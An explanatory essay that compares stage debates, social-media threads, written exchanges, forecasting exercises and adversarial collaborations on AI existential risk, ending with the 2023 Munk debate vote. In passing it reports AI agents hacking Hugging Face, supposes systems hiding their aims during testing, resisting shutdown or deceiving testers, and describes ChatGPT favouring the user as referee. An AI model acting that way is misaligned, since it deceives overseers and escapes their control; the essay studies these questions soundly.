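# Formats for debating AI risk: which ones clarify disagreement and change minds

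## The two camps, the five formats and what counts as progress

The debate over AI risk is about whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. The concerned camp gives that outcome a substantial probability, and the skeptical camp gives it a very low one. The two camps have argued on stage, on social media, in recorded conversations, in essays and in joint forecasting exercises. Some of these formats may push participants to find the exact point of disagreement and revise their views, while others may mostly reward a good performance.

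### What the camps disagree about

Participants often give their position as a "p(doom)", a personal probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists figures ranging from 0% for Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned of the danger for decades. It lists about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun. These figures are rough. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization, and there is no standard method for estimating it. The figures can also cover different periods. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was not unreasonable, as Dong Jing reported in *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.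 That is consistent with his 50% figure, which has no deadline.

People who share some worries about AI still disagree about timing. Paul Christiano, a longtime AI safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects the prediction of extinction by 2030 but accepts that AI already does harm and carries many real risks.

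The two camps disagree most deeply about how AI could cause a catastrophe. The concerned camp worries most about misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest skeptical answer in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, with people in control throughout. They argue that a system that misread its instructions would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with major ones. The concerned camp replies that a sufficiently capable system could behave well in minor jobs while it waited for a chance to pursue its own aims. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix, partly with the help of AI.

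Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar divide in a survey of 111 AI experts. Their answers clustered into two views, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. Many respondents fit neither cluster neatly. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and roughly ten of the respondents were safety researchers. In a larger 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more, according to Alexander (2026) in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*.

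Skeptics also differ among themselves. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun has "zero concerns" about recent incidents with rogue AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor take misuse by criminals and terrorists seriously. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, treats the doom story as something the AI industry has imposed on everyone else.

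The gap matters because a policy that protects people if one camp is right may hurt them if the other is. Governments could try to limit who controls the most powerful AI by requiring licenses or banning models that anyone can download. That might contain a dangerous superintelligence, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is an ordinary technology, these restrictions would mainly concentrate the market and create single points of failure. They prefer resilience, which means hardening society against attacks and accidents from any source. They admit that one way to do this, spreading open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they add that restrictions would keep rivals from catching up for a few months at most. Both camps can support transparency rules and audits,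 but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise will work on other policies.

Some skeptics also object to p(doom) itself. An insurer can count past car accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds, but nobody has a comparable set of cases or a precise model for AI catastrophe. Using a format that requires numbers therefore means these skeptics must accept a premise they dispute before the discussion starts.

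### Five formats

In the autumn of 2026, two writers argued about AI risk in several formats over about nine weeks. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger in the concerned camp, used a post on X to challenge the psychologist Steven Pinker, a skeptic, to a public debate. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined, calling formal debates with an audience vote "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He objected that they reduce a complex issue to two sides, favor clever put-downs and depend on who turns up to watch. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, agreed that such events are bad for finding the truth, but he had wanted to confront Pinker with Pinker's own past statements. He answered the arguments in writing instead, and Pinker (2026) replied in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which the magazine Quillette lists as a 52-minute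 read.

Both men objected to debating on stage, though they agreed on little else. Their objections concern particular features of a format, and the five main formats differ on most of those features.

| Format | Audience | Time and medium | Moderator | Positions before and after | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage debate | A hall, plus viewers online | An hour or two of speech | Yes, mainly to keep time | Often the audience's, rarely the speakers' | Rare, apart from the vote |
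| Social-media thread | Anyone on the platform | Minutes to days of short posts | None | No systematic record | At each writer's whim |
| Recorded dialogue or closed workshop | Later listeners, or nobody | Hours of speech | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Written exchange | Readers | Days to months of long texts | An editor at most | Only what the writers disclose | Optional |
| Joint forecasting exercise | Usually nobody until publication | Weeks or months, mostly in writing | Organizers who set the questions | Yes, for each participant | Required |

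These are typical cases, and organizers can change them. A debating society, for example, could ask its speakers for probabilities when they arrive. Audience size also varies enormously within a single format. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His opening post drew 169 million views, according to *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026). One prominent reply questioned whether six weeks in the job had qualified him to make his argument, without addressing the argument itself.

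### Cruxes and double cruxes

A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their view on the main question. A double crux is a crux for both sides, on which they hold opposite views. The term "double crux" comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning.

CFAR's example is school uniforms. Suppose one parent favors them because they make it harder for rich and poor children to judge each other by their clothes. Another parent opposes them and doesn't believe they have this effect. If the first would drop the idea on learning that they don't, and the second would accept it on learning that they do, the parents have a double crux. They can then look at what happens in schools. CFAR counts this as progress even before anyone has looked, because the parents now agree about what the answer depends on. The method is less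 developed than the definition. CFAR concedes that its instructions for finding cruxes are the weakest part, and Sabien, in *Double Crux*, calls the handbook version preliminary.

Few people hold views on AI that flip from yes to no. *List your AI X-Risk cruxes!* therefore uses a looser definition, under which a crux is an uncertainty whose resolution would significantly shift a person's probability of catastrophe. Let D be an existential catastrophe and C a possible crux. A consistent person's estimate satisfies

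P(D) = P(D | C) × P(C) + P(D | not C) × (1 − P(C)).

One candidate for C is the claim that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, which Field put to the experts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a concerned person gives C a 25% chance and puts the chance of catastrophe at 4% if C is true and 40% if it is false, or 31% overall. A skeptic gives C a 98% chance and puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% if C is true and 20% if it is false, or about 0.5% overall. Most of the gap comes from C. If the skeptic became certain that the off switch can fail, their estimate would rise from 0.5% to 20%. If the concerned person became certain that it always works, their estimate would fall from 31% to 4%. The example also shows why double cruxes are hard to find in practice, since C hardly feels like an open question to someone who is 98% sure of it.

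In Field's survey, respondents who wanted human-level AI soon averaged 3.4 out of 5 in agreement with the off-switch claim, and those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. This makes the claim a good candidate for a crux but doesn't prove it is one, since people can hold two beliefs without basing either on the other. Some disagreements also go deeper than any single claim about machines, to what counts as evidence, and one more observation is unlikely to settle them. *Some "meta-cruxes" for AI x-risk debates* describes worried people who trust a chain of reasoning and unworried people who want empirical evidence or a proof before they pay attention.

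### Four tests of progress

Argumentative progress means that a disagreement becomes more precise, better understood by both sides, or smaller for reasons the participants can name. Three questions check for it, and a fourth checks for accuracy:

1. Can each side state the other's case to the other's satisfaction?
2. Is there a crux so precise that an observation could settle it?
3. Did a participant report an update and name the argument behind it?
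4. Did later events bear the update out?

Capable writers on both sides have trouble stating an opponent's case accurately. Pinker described the doom scenarios as treating intelligence as a single quantity that reaches perfect omniscience at its maximum. Alexander answered that his argument assumes only that each generation of models is more intelligent than the last and that one of them will eventually pass human level. On the concerned side, the AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* attributes six theses to Narayanan and Kapoor. One is that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible, which is close to what they wrote. Another is that nobody should prepare for risks that are insufficiently immediate. They probably would not endorse this one, since they ask policymakers to build early warning systems and to be ready to change course.

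The need for a precise crux is obvious when both sides feel confirmed by the same event. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that such agents do what people ask of them, and he blamed leaky, badly designed test environments. Dong reports that Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, wrote in September that recent events showed AI systems planning over days or weeks. Both readings can be true. LeCun and Bengio had not agreed in advance on what kind of incident would count against either of them, so the incidents could not settle much between them. CFAR advises people to say beforehand what would make them stop believing a claim, with numbers where possible.

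Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could help show whether it is. They also support adversarial collaborations, in which people who disagree jointly design the questions or tests meant to settle the matter. Yet in the same essay they predict that the difference in worldviews will probably never be resolved empirically.

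An update is any change in the probability or position a person holds. Someone may update because of an argument, but also because of the morning's news or a wish to please the host, so the reason matters as much as the change. The update also has to be a participant's. An audience vote measures changes in listeners' views, and many listeners may have arrived with no firm opinion and may respond to charm. The vote can swing even if neither speaker changes their mind. *Munk AI debate*, a post by a supporter of the concerned side, lists five ways in which the speakers at the 2023 Munk Debate on AI talked past one another, none of which an audience poll would register. Persuading the public is different from persuading a participant, though it may matter more for policy.

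Two sides can converge, narrowing the gap between their views, while becoming less accurate, so convergence alone doesn't show that a debate succeeded. Suppose two forecasters put the chance of some AI milestone within a year at 20% and 60%. After a discussion they settle on 30%, and then the milestone arrives. A common measure of error, the Brier score, squares the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens. The forecasters' average error was 0.40 before they talked and 0.49 afterward. Convergence can also happen without any new evidence. *Some "meta-cruxes" for AI x-risk debates* points out that people's forecasts would move closer together if everyone simply deferred more to experts and peers. If those experts were wrong, the people who deferred to them would be wrong too.

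Later events are a poor test of the main question. If one person gives extinction by 2040 a 1% chance and another gives it 25%, and 2040 passes safely, the outcome favors the skeptic by a factor of only 0.99/0.75, or about 1.3. An onlooker who began evenly split between them should end up at roughly 57 to 43 in the skeptic's favor. If extinction does happen, nobody will be alive to compare the forecasts. Smaller claims are easier to check against events. By Alexander's account, Pinker guessed in 2022 that larger language models would keep failing at problems like adding one trophy to two. GPT-4, released the following year, answered the trophy problem correctly.

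## What theory and experiments say about how format shapes argument

People who debate AI risk on stage have an audience and a time limit, and they can't look anything up. People in a joint forecasting exercise usually work for weeks without an audience, and they have to give numerical estimates. Each of these features could affect whether anyone changes their mind. Psychologists have tested some of them directly, though mostly on topics other than AI.

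### Audiences, clocks, writing and numbers

An audience makes it harder to concede a point. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman said in Collaborative Fund's *A Chat With Daniel Kahneman* that people get invested in their ideas, especially in public, and that most of them consider "flip-flopping" a bad word. He thought scientists were better at giving credit for a change of mind. Public figures in the AI debate can't count on that credit. Someone known for a p(doom) of 90%, or for mocking the idea of doom, may have a book and a following that depend on that view.

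Time limits favor claims that can be made quickly. "We can just switch it off" takes two seconds to say. To answer it, a speaker worried about AI risk has to explain why a system with a goal might resist shutdown, why it might hide this during testing and why its owners might not notice. Skeptics have the same problem when an opponent mentions extinction and they need ten minutes to explain how slowly businesses adopt new machines. Short retorts therefore do well whatever their content. *The Tribalism of Truth*, a popular article on the psychology of argument, recalls the presidential debate in which Hillary Clinton called Donald Trump a puppet and he answered that she was the puppet.

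Writing gives people time to check claims. According to the blog post *Better debates*, people in conversation cite statistics that nobody present can investigate. In a written debate, a reader can open the source, and an opponent can quote the exact words. But a writer can also ignore an awkward question for months, which is hard to do in person.

Giving probabilities as numbers makes it harder to be vague. Christiano's "meaningful risk" could mean 2% or 40%, and two people could argue about whether the risk is meaningful even though both put it at 5%. Numbers help only people who think they mean something, and some skeptics deny that any probability of AI catastrophe does.

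### Reasoning as a tool for persuasion

The best-known theory connecting these points comes from *Why do humans reason?*, a 2011 article by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber. They proposed that reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people, whereas most accounts treat it as a way for individuals to improve their own beliefs. Listeners have to guard against dishonest or incompetent speakers, so they check how far they trust a speaker and whether a claim fits what they already believe. A speaker they don't fully trust can still convince them by starting from premises they accept and showing that the conclusion follows. Argument can therefore lead listeners to accept good information that they would otherwise have rejected out of suspicion.

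On this theory, people should be biased when they produce arguments and much better when they judge someone else's. Reasons on the other side are of little use to a person trying to convince others, so Mercier and Sperber expect people who reason to persuade to look only for support. Psychologists call this habit confirmation bias and usually treat it as a defect. People do seem to judge others' arguments well when they have a reason to. In one experiment that Mercier and Sperber review, mock jurors reached a verdict and then heard an alternative, and nearly all of them could find arguments against the alternative. In another, students heard a proposal for a compulsory final exam, and those who would have to take it responded much more to strong arguments than to weak ones.

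People can do much better on a reasoning problem when they work on it in a small group. In the Wason selection task, a person sees four cards showing, for example, E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The person has to say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. About 10% of people get it right alone, while Mercier and Sperber report 80% for people who worked in groups.

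In a typical experiment of this kind, participants solve problems alone, then in groups of four or five, then alone again. The last stage shows whether they understood the answer or merely went along with it. Transcripts of the card task suggest that they understood it, since most participants gave up their first answer only when the others had thoroughly convinced them it was wrong. On some tasks, no one in the group had the whole answer at the start, and the group put it together from answers that were each partly right.

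People recognize the correct answer to the card task once someone explains it. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe has no such answer yet, so the experiments give little reason to expect that the correct side will win that argument. Their results should apply better to parts of the debate that resemble the card task, such as whether someone's conditional probabilities are consistent or whether a study found what a speaker claims.

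Some commentators replied that reasoning may have begun as argument but that people have since used it for solitary reflection. That dispute doesn't matter much here, because experimenters can observe the difference between producing and judging arguments, whatever its origin.

Mercier and Sperber's theory has fairly clear implications for the five formats, though they did not discuss debates about AI. On a stage, neither speaker has much reason to judge the other's arguments fairly, so listeners should learn more than speakers. A long private conversation between people who really disagree should work better, because each person can object to a weak argument within seconds, and the other then has to improve it or drop it. An essayist works alone and will tend to collect support for their own view, which makes the reply more valuable than the essay. A lone forecaster will tend to find reasons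 for whatever number came to mind first, unless the organizers make forecasters answer one another.

Social media could moderate opinions or harden them. A thread in which strangers sincerely disagree somewhat resembles the group experiments, and discussion among people who disagree often makes their views less extreme. If everyone in the thread already agrees, each person adds another reason for the shared view and nobody examines any of them. Mercier and Sperber expect opinions to harden in that case, and the same would apply to a closed workshop made up entirely of AI safety researchers.

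### Anonymous rounds of estimates

When a group meets face to face, a senior person may speak first and the others may defer, or someone may stick to a bad estimate because everybody heard it. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, tries to keep the exchange of information while removing the social pressure. Each expert gives an estimate privately. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with the reasons behind them. The experts then revise their estimates without knowing who said what, so they can change their minds without losing face. After a few rounds, the coordinator takes the median or the average.

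The psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were usually more accurate than ordinary discussion groups. Many of those experiments gave students general-knowledge questions whose answers the researchers could look up. Experts estimating the chance of an unprecedented event face a very different task.

The Delphi method can also remove too much debate. In the experiments that Mercier and Sperber reviewed, groups performed better only when their members debated. If a Delphi exercise circulates only the median estimate, participants learn the group's view but get no reason to think it is right. On AI risk, estimates could drift toward the median for years with no outcome to correct them.

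### Arguing to win and arguing to learn

An organizer can also change the participants' goal without changing the format. In *The influence of social interaction on intuitions of objectivity and subjectivity*, Fisher, Knobe and colleagues recruited 130 people online and paired them with people who disagreed with them on subjects such as abortion and same-sex marriage. Each pair had three four-minute exchanges in a private chat room. The researchers told some pairs that the exchange was highly competitive and that the task was to outperform the other person, and told the rest that it was highly cooperative and that the task was to learn as much as possible.

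After each exchange, participants rated how much they agreed that, when people hold opposite views on the topic, at least one side must be wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, the competitors averaged 4.24 and the cooperators 3.39. Another 100 people who rated the same topics without arguing averaged 4.44, about the same as the competitors. The instruction to learn therefore seems to have lowered the cooperators' ratings.

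Three follow-up experiments replaced the conversation with short essays, which participants wrote for a reader they expected to disagree with them. The instructions alone still had an effect, though a smaller one.

| Set-up | Participants | Average when competing | Average when cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live chat with an opponent | 130 | 4.24 | 3.39 |
| Essay for an expected opponent | 213 | 4.76 | 4.33 |
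| Essay, with a direct question about objective truth | 250 | 5.33 | 4.85 |
| Essay, with a promise that ratings were anonymous | 250 | 4.65 | 4.08 |

In a further experiment with 199 people, half had to answer questions as their opponent would, with a bonus for accuracy. This did not change how they saw the question, and their ratings averaged 4.48, against 4.47 for everyone else.

These experiments did not show that cooperative arguments change minds. In the first essay experiment, competitors and cooperators were about equally confident afterward, at 6.02 and 6.09 out of 7, and their positions did not differ significantly. But cooperators believed less strongly that the question has a right answer. That is a drawback for friendly conversations about AI risk, because whether AI will kill everyone is a question of fact, and people who leave thinking the answer depends on one's point of view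 have misunderstood it. The effect may be weaker on factual questions, since the topics in these experiments mostly concerned morality and public policy.

Fisher and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment by two of the team, in which arguing in private put people in a mindset to learn, while arguing in public put them in a mindset to win. This is directly relevant to the drawbacks of an audience, but it comes from an unpublished manuscript. They also note that competition can help, because a determined opponent finds the weak places in an argument, which may improve it over time.

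People do update on contested subjects when nobody they know is watching. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate the accuracy of political statements, such as the claim that the economy does better under Democratic presidents. Participants then read evidence for the statement, formatted like a blog post, and rated the statement again. In the second of two studies, with 3,726 people, 54% to 67% moved toward the evidence, depending on the topic, and 11% to 17% moved away from it. The participants saw evidence for only one side, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. They also had no reputation at stake, unlike the people who usually argue about AI in public.

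It is easier to make a debate more civil than to get people to change their minds. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* describes an experiment that randomly gave some people in divisive political chats an AI assistant that suggested rewordings, which they could send, edit or ignore. The conversations improved, and the participants became more willing to understand opposing views and let others express them. Such changes would be welcome in the AI debate, where the two camps often attribute bad motives to each other, but someone can listen patiently to an argument and still give it no weight.

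### What the audience gets from a debate

A debate can be worth holding even if neither speaker changes their mind. *Better debates* points out that debaters have to explain their evidence and logic clearly enough for another person to follow, and that the audience learns where a rival expert thinks a position is weak. Neither Yudkowsky nor the economist Robin Hanson changed his mind much in their very long written argument about AI, but its defenders say it let other people examine intuitions that the two had never fully spelled out before.

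Some experimental evidence from debates between AI systems supports this. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025), people with either mainstream or skeptical beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change judged factual claims with help from two AI systems arguing opposite sides or from a single AI adviser. They did 4% to 10% better with the debate. The comparison somewhat favors debate, because one debater always argued for the right answer, while the single adviser did so only half the time. The researchers could also score the judges because they knew which claims were true. Nobody can do that for claims about what AI will do in 2040, and a debate about those might make judges more confident without making them more accurate.

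The case against debate is that the usual kind wastes most of this potential. *Better debates* argues that "debates usually suck" because people talk past each other, spend time on claims that wouldn't change anyone's mind, and never find out whether checkable claims are true. Fixed speaking turns make this worse by preventing real back-and-forth.

The post suggests holding several rounds, so that debaters can collect data or reconsider between them. Assistants would check claims during the debate and keep a list of definitions and cruxes on a screen, and a facilitator would notice when someone dodged a question. Debaters would try to pass an Ideological Turing Test, which means stating an opponent's view so well that a listener would take the speaker for a believer. Nobody would vote on a winner. The post describes these ideas as "armchair speculation" and recommends testing them first on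 concrete subjects with plenty of data, such as whether to take a dietary supplement, and leaving disputes about AI policy until last. That order is sensible, but it means the first tests will be on questions where the truth is unusually easy to find.

In debating societies, speakers argue for whichever side the organizers assign. Some studies have linked this kind of debate to less confirmation bias and less polarization. A student who drew the skeptical side by lot can abandon it an hour later without consequence. Organizers of most AI risk debates instead invite people because of their known views and ask them to defend those views.

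### Adversarial collaboration in other sciences

Adversarial collaboration removes several of these obstacles because the opponents have to agree on a test before they know the result. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, Kahneman said he first experienced it some 40 years earlier, while working with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. They disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. They still designed many successful experiments together, but they found it hard to build a coherent theory.

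*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) is the best-known early example of adversarial collaboration. The paper presented the method as new, but the journal soon published an *Erratum* (2001) correcting this claim. Edwin Locke had already used the method with two "antagonists", Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who disagreed about whether people should take part in setting their own goals.

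The 2001 dispute concerned Linda, a fictional woman described as a bright philosophy graduate who had campaigned for social justice. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that people thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. That cannot be true, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig thought the mistake disappeared when researchers asked about numbers of people and worded the question clearly. He suggested that some people read "bank tellers and active feminists" as covering both groups, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". Kahneman accepted that "and" can be ambiguous but did not believe this explained the result.

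With Barbara Mellers as arbiter, Hertwig and Kahneman agreed to ask separate groups how many of 100 people like Linda fit one description or another. Hertwig proposed the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which he expected to stop people from giving a higher number for feminist bank tellers than for all bank tellers. Kahneman expected the mistake to persist. It did in the first experiment, where groups of about 108 people gave average estimates of 24.6 for bank tellers and 40.2 for Hertwig's phrase. The mistake also appeared with a second wording, "who are", which both had expected to prevent it.

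Each side could then propose one more experiment. Hertwig removed an unrelated item that participants had also had to judge, and the mistake disappeared, with estimates of 21.4 and 21.8. Kahneman added five unrelated items and asked participants to rank them all first, and the mistake returned, with estimates of 14.3 and 22.8. The two men interpreted the results differently. They wrote in the article that they still disagreed, but they considered the collaboration a success because they had found surprising results and new hypotheses to test. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues later ran a replication with 1,032 participants and reported in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* that their results for Linda supported Tversky and Kahneman's account.

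The article also contains a protocol that later projects have adapted. Participants should name in advance the results that would change their minds, at least to some extent, and say how they would interpret unexpected results. The arbiter writes this down to prevent later arguments about who predicted what. Participants should also expect the first study to settle nothing, because people find inventive ways to explain away results they dislike. If the participants still disagree at the end, they write separate discussions of an agreed length.

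In his Edge lecture, Kahneman concluded that "people don't change their minds." He thought people believe their reasons because they already hold the conclusion, so refuting the reasons doesn't change the belief.

The best evidence on whether he was right comes from Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. They contacted 87 people from 18 projects and got replies from 29, covering 13 of the projects. Asked whether either side had shifted its views, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated. A typical complicated answer was that the studies had shown when each side's intuition holds.

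These figures probably overstate how much people updated. Those who reported a change said either that both sides had moved about equally or that their adversary had moved toward them. Five complained that their adversary had not moved far enough, and nobody said the results had favored the other side. All respondents came from projects that had finished or nearly finished, so the survey missed any collaborations that broke down in anger.

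Still, 27 of the 29 participants said they would do it again, nine of them with conditions, and none thought the work was worse than their other research. They reported little conflict, possibly because of the arbiters, who sometimes paused heated meetings or moved the two sides into separate email threads. One participant found the usual sequence of article, comment and reply "much more confrontational". Most written debate about AI risk also takes place through articles and replies.

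Agreeing on facts turned out to be easier than agreeing on what they meant. The blog-post experiment by Bowes and colleagues was itself an adversarial collaboration, about whether conservatives are more rigid in their beliefs than liberals. The adversaries listed 44 ways researchers had measured rigidity and rejected any that one of them considered flawed, which left only the degree to which people update on evidence. They then tested 6,181 people and agreed on the results. On a scale from −100 to 100, people who were one standard deviation more conservative updated about one point less. But the adversaries had deliberately not set a threshold for how large an effect would matter, and they accepted that supporters of either theory could take the result as a victory. Two camps in the AI debate could easily end up in the same position, agreeing that a model deceived its testers in 3% of trials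 but disagreeing completely about whether that is alarming.

Setting thresholds in advance helps, but it doesn't force anyone to concede. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a network influence one another, and its supporters expect to find it mainly toward the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory ties consciousness to information being broadcast across the brain, and gives a central role to the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Supporters of both theories helped write the predictions, the criteria for passing and failing, and what each outcome would mean. Neutral teams then recorded the brain activity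 of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes.

Both theories failed an important test. Workspace theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex would respond in a burst when an image appeared and again when it vanished, but the second burst was generally missing. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronized for as long as a person saw the image, but the researchers found only brief synchrony. The neutral researchers then declined to give a verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves, while each camp supplied its own interpretation. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that supporters of workspace theory have also published their own reading of the data.

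The theories could survive because the study tested where consciousness happens in the brain, and their mathematical or computational cores are much harder to test. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged that a theorist could change the location and keep the core. AI forecasters can revise their views in a similar way. If AI agents have not transformed office work by a certain date, a concerned forecaster can choose a later date and keep the argument about misalignment. If the agents have transformed it by then, a skeptic can accept faster adoption and still expect people to stay in control.

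Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026) is harsher, arguing that the few existing collaborations show no sign of overcoming human bias and tend to end by calling for more research. The blog's author, Ulrich Schimmack, suggested using AI as a referee because it has no stake in the outcome. He asked ChatGPT to score his own dispute with a biostatistician. Its report declared him the winner by five goals to four, but also told him to bring any new simulations "here first". Because it was advising one side, ChatGPT was not much of an improvement as a referee.

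AI may be more useful for preparing a test than for judging the result. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (June 2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models to sort out competing claims and draft experiments. The dispute was about whether people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display even more when the same group is a minority where they live. Researchers from both camps refined the designs and ran two preregistered experiments, which found that people do. The camps' confidence in the key hypotheses then converged. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the AI caused the convergence. The question was also narrow enough for two experiments to answer.

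Nobody can run the decisive experiment on AI catastrophe, so collaborations between concerned and skeptical forecasters have to use earlier events as stand-ins. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from another collaboration on consciousness, describes the risk that adversaries looking for tests on which every theory makes a prediction will end up with tests that are peripheral to all of them. For example, the two camps of forecasters could probably agree on how to measure AI's share of programming work in 2028, but the answer may not matter much to either camp's view of extinction.

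## Before-and-after polls at stage events

The organizers of a stage debate can get a result the same evening by asking the audience to vote before the speakers begin and again after they finish, whereas adversarial collaborators can spend months agreeing on a test. At least two events on AI risk have produced such figures: a debate in Toronto in 2023 and a book talk at Harvard in 2026.

### The Munk Debate of June 2023

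A Canadian charity has run the Munk Debates, a series of public debates in Toronto, since 2008. The debate on June 22, 2023, was on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat." Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion. LeCun, then at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. The event sold out Roy Thomson Hall, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*.

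*Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023), written by a supporter of the concerned side, gives the fullest account. Each speaker had six minutes to open and a short rebuttal, then there were about 40 minutes of open discussion before closing statements. In the opening vote, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. The organizers also asked whether the debate might change people's minds, and 92% said yes. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, called this extraordinary and possibly a record for the series.

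At the end the voting system failed. Griffiths asked for a show of hands, and von Wendt counted the people visible behind the stage in the video and found nearly a tie. Figures of 61% to 39% then appeared on the screen without explanation. The organizers asked the audience to vote by email and later posted a result of 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the official outcome as "Swing: -3% (Con team win)". The technology blog Global Nerdy, in *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, put the Con team's gain at 4%, probably because of rounding.

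Under the rules of the series, the side that gains votes wins, so LeCun and Mitchell won even though nearly two-thirds of the voters still sided with their opponents. The rule is sensible because a simple majority vote would mostly reward the view the audience already held. But a three-point swing is very weak evidence that the arguments changed minds.

One problem with the email vote is that, as Von Wendt notes, the number of people who answered is unknown. If nobody had changed their mind, but 40% of the motion's opponents and only 35% of its supporters had answered the email, the result would still have moved from 67–33 to 64–36.

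A side that starts with a large majority also has more votes to lose. If 9% of the people on each side had switched at random, the motion would have lost about six points of support and gained about three. A commenter on von Wendt's post suggested that this could happen when people with no firm opinion hear two equally clever-sounding teams, conclude that the matter is complicated, and drift toward 50–50, whatever the arguments were.

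Munk Debates (2023) announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, but that is the net change. If the same people voted both times, anywhere from 3% to 69% of them could have switched sides. The vote therefore can't show whether the 92% who called themselves persuadable were right.

The swing was small even for the Munk debates, where the median across the 33 with a recorded result is six points. A November 2026 debate on whether liberalism had failed America had a swing of 28 points. In 2018 the organizers announced that Steve Bannon had won over the audience, then blamed a technical error and corrected the result to no change.

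### How the speakers talked past each other

The wording of the motion makes the vote even harder to interpret. *Munk Debate on AI*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Tegmark said his side was only arguing that the risk was "not zero percent", while LeCun called it "negligible". Someone who put the risk at one in a million could have agreed with both of them. The post suggests motions about policy, such as whether to slow down AI research or whether researchers should release the most advanced models openly. Speakers would then disagree more plainly. But people can want to slow AI down because of jobs or misinformation, so the vote would be a poorer guide to their views on extinction risk.

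Von Wendt also summarized where each speaker stood, as he understood them:

| Question | Tegmark | Bengio | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is a catastrophe? | Above 10% | No figure | About as likely as an asteroid wiping us out | Negligible |
| Is superhuman AI coming in the foreseeable future? | Yes | Yes, in 5 to 20 years | Yes, but important elements are missing | No |
| Would it seek power? | Yes | Yes | No, developers will make it docile | No, AI has no will of its own |
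| Could malicious people cause a catastrophe with it? | Yes | Yes | No, good people will have better AI | No, it won't make existing threats much worse |

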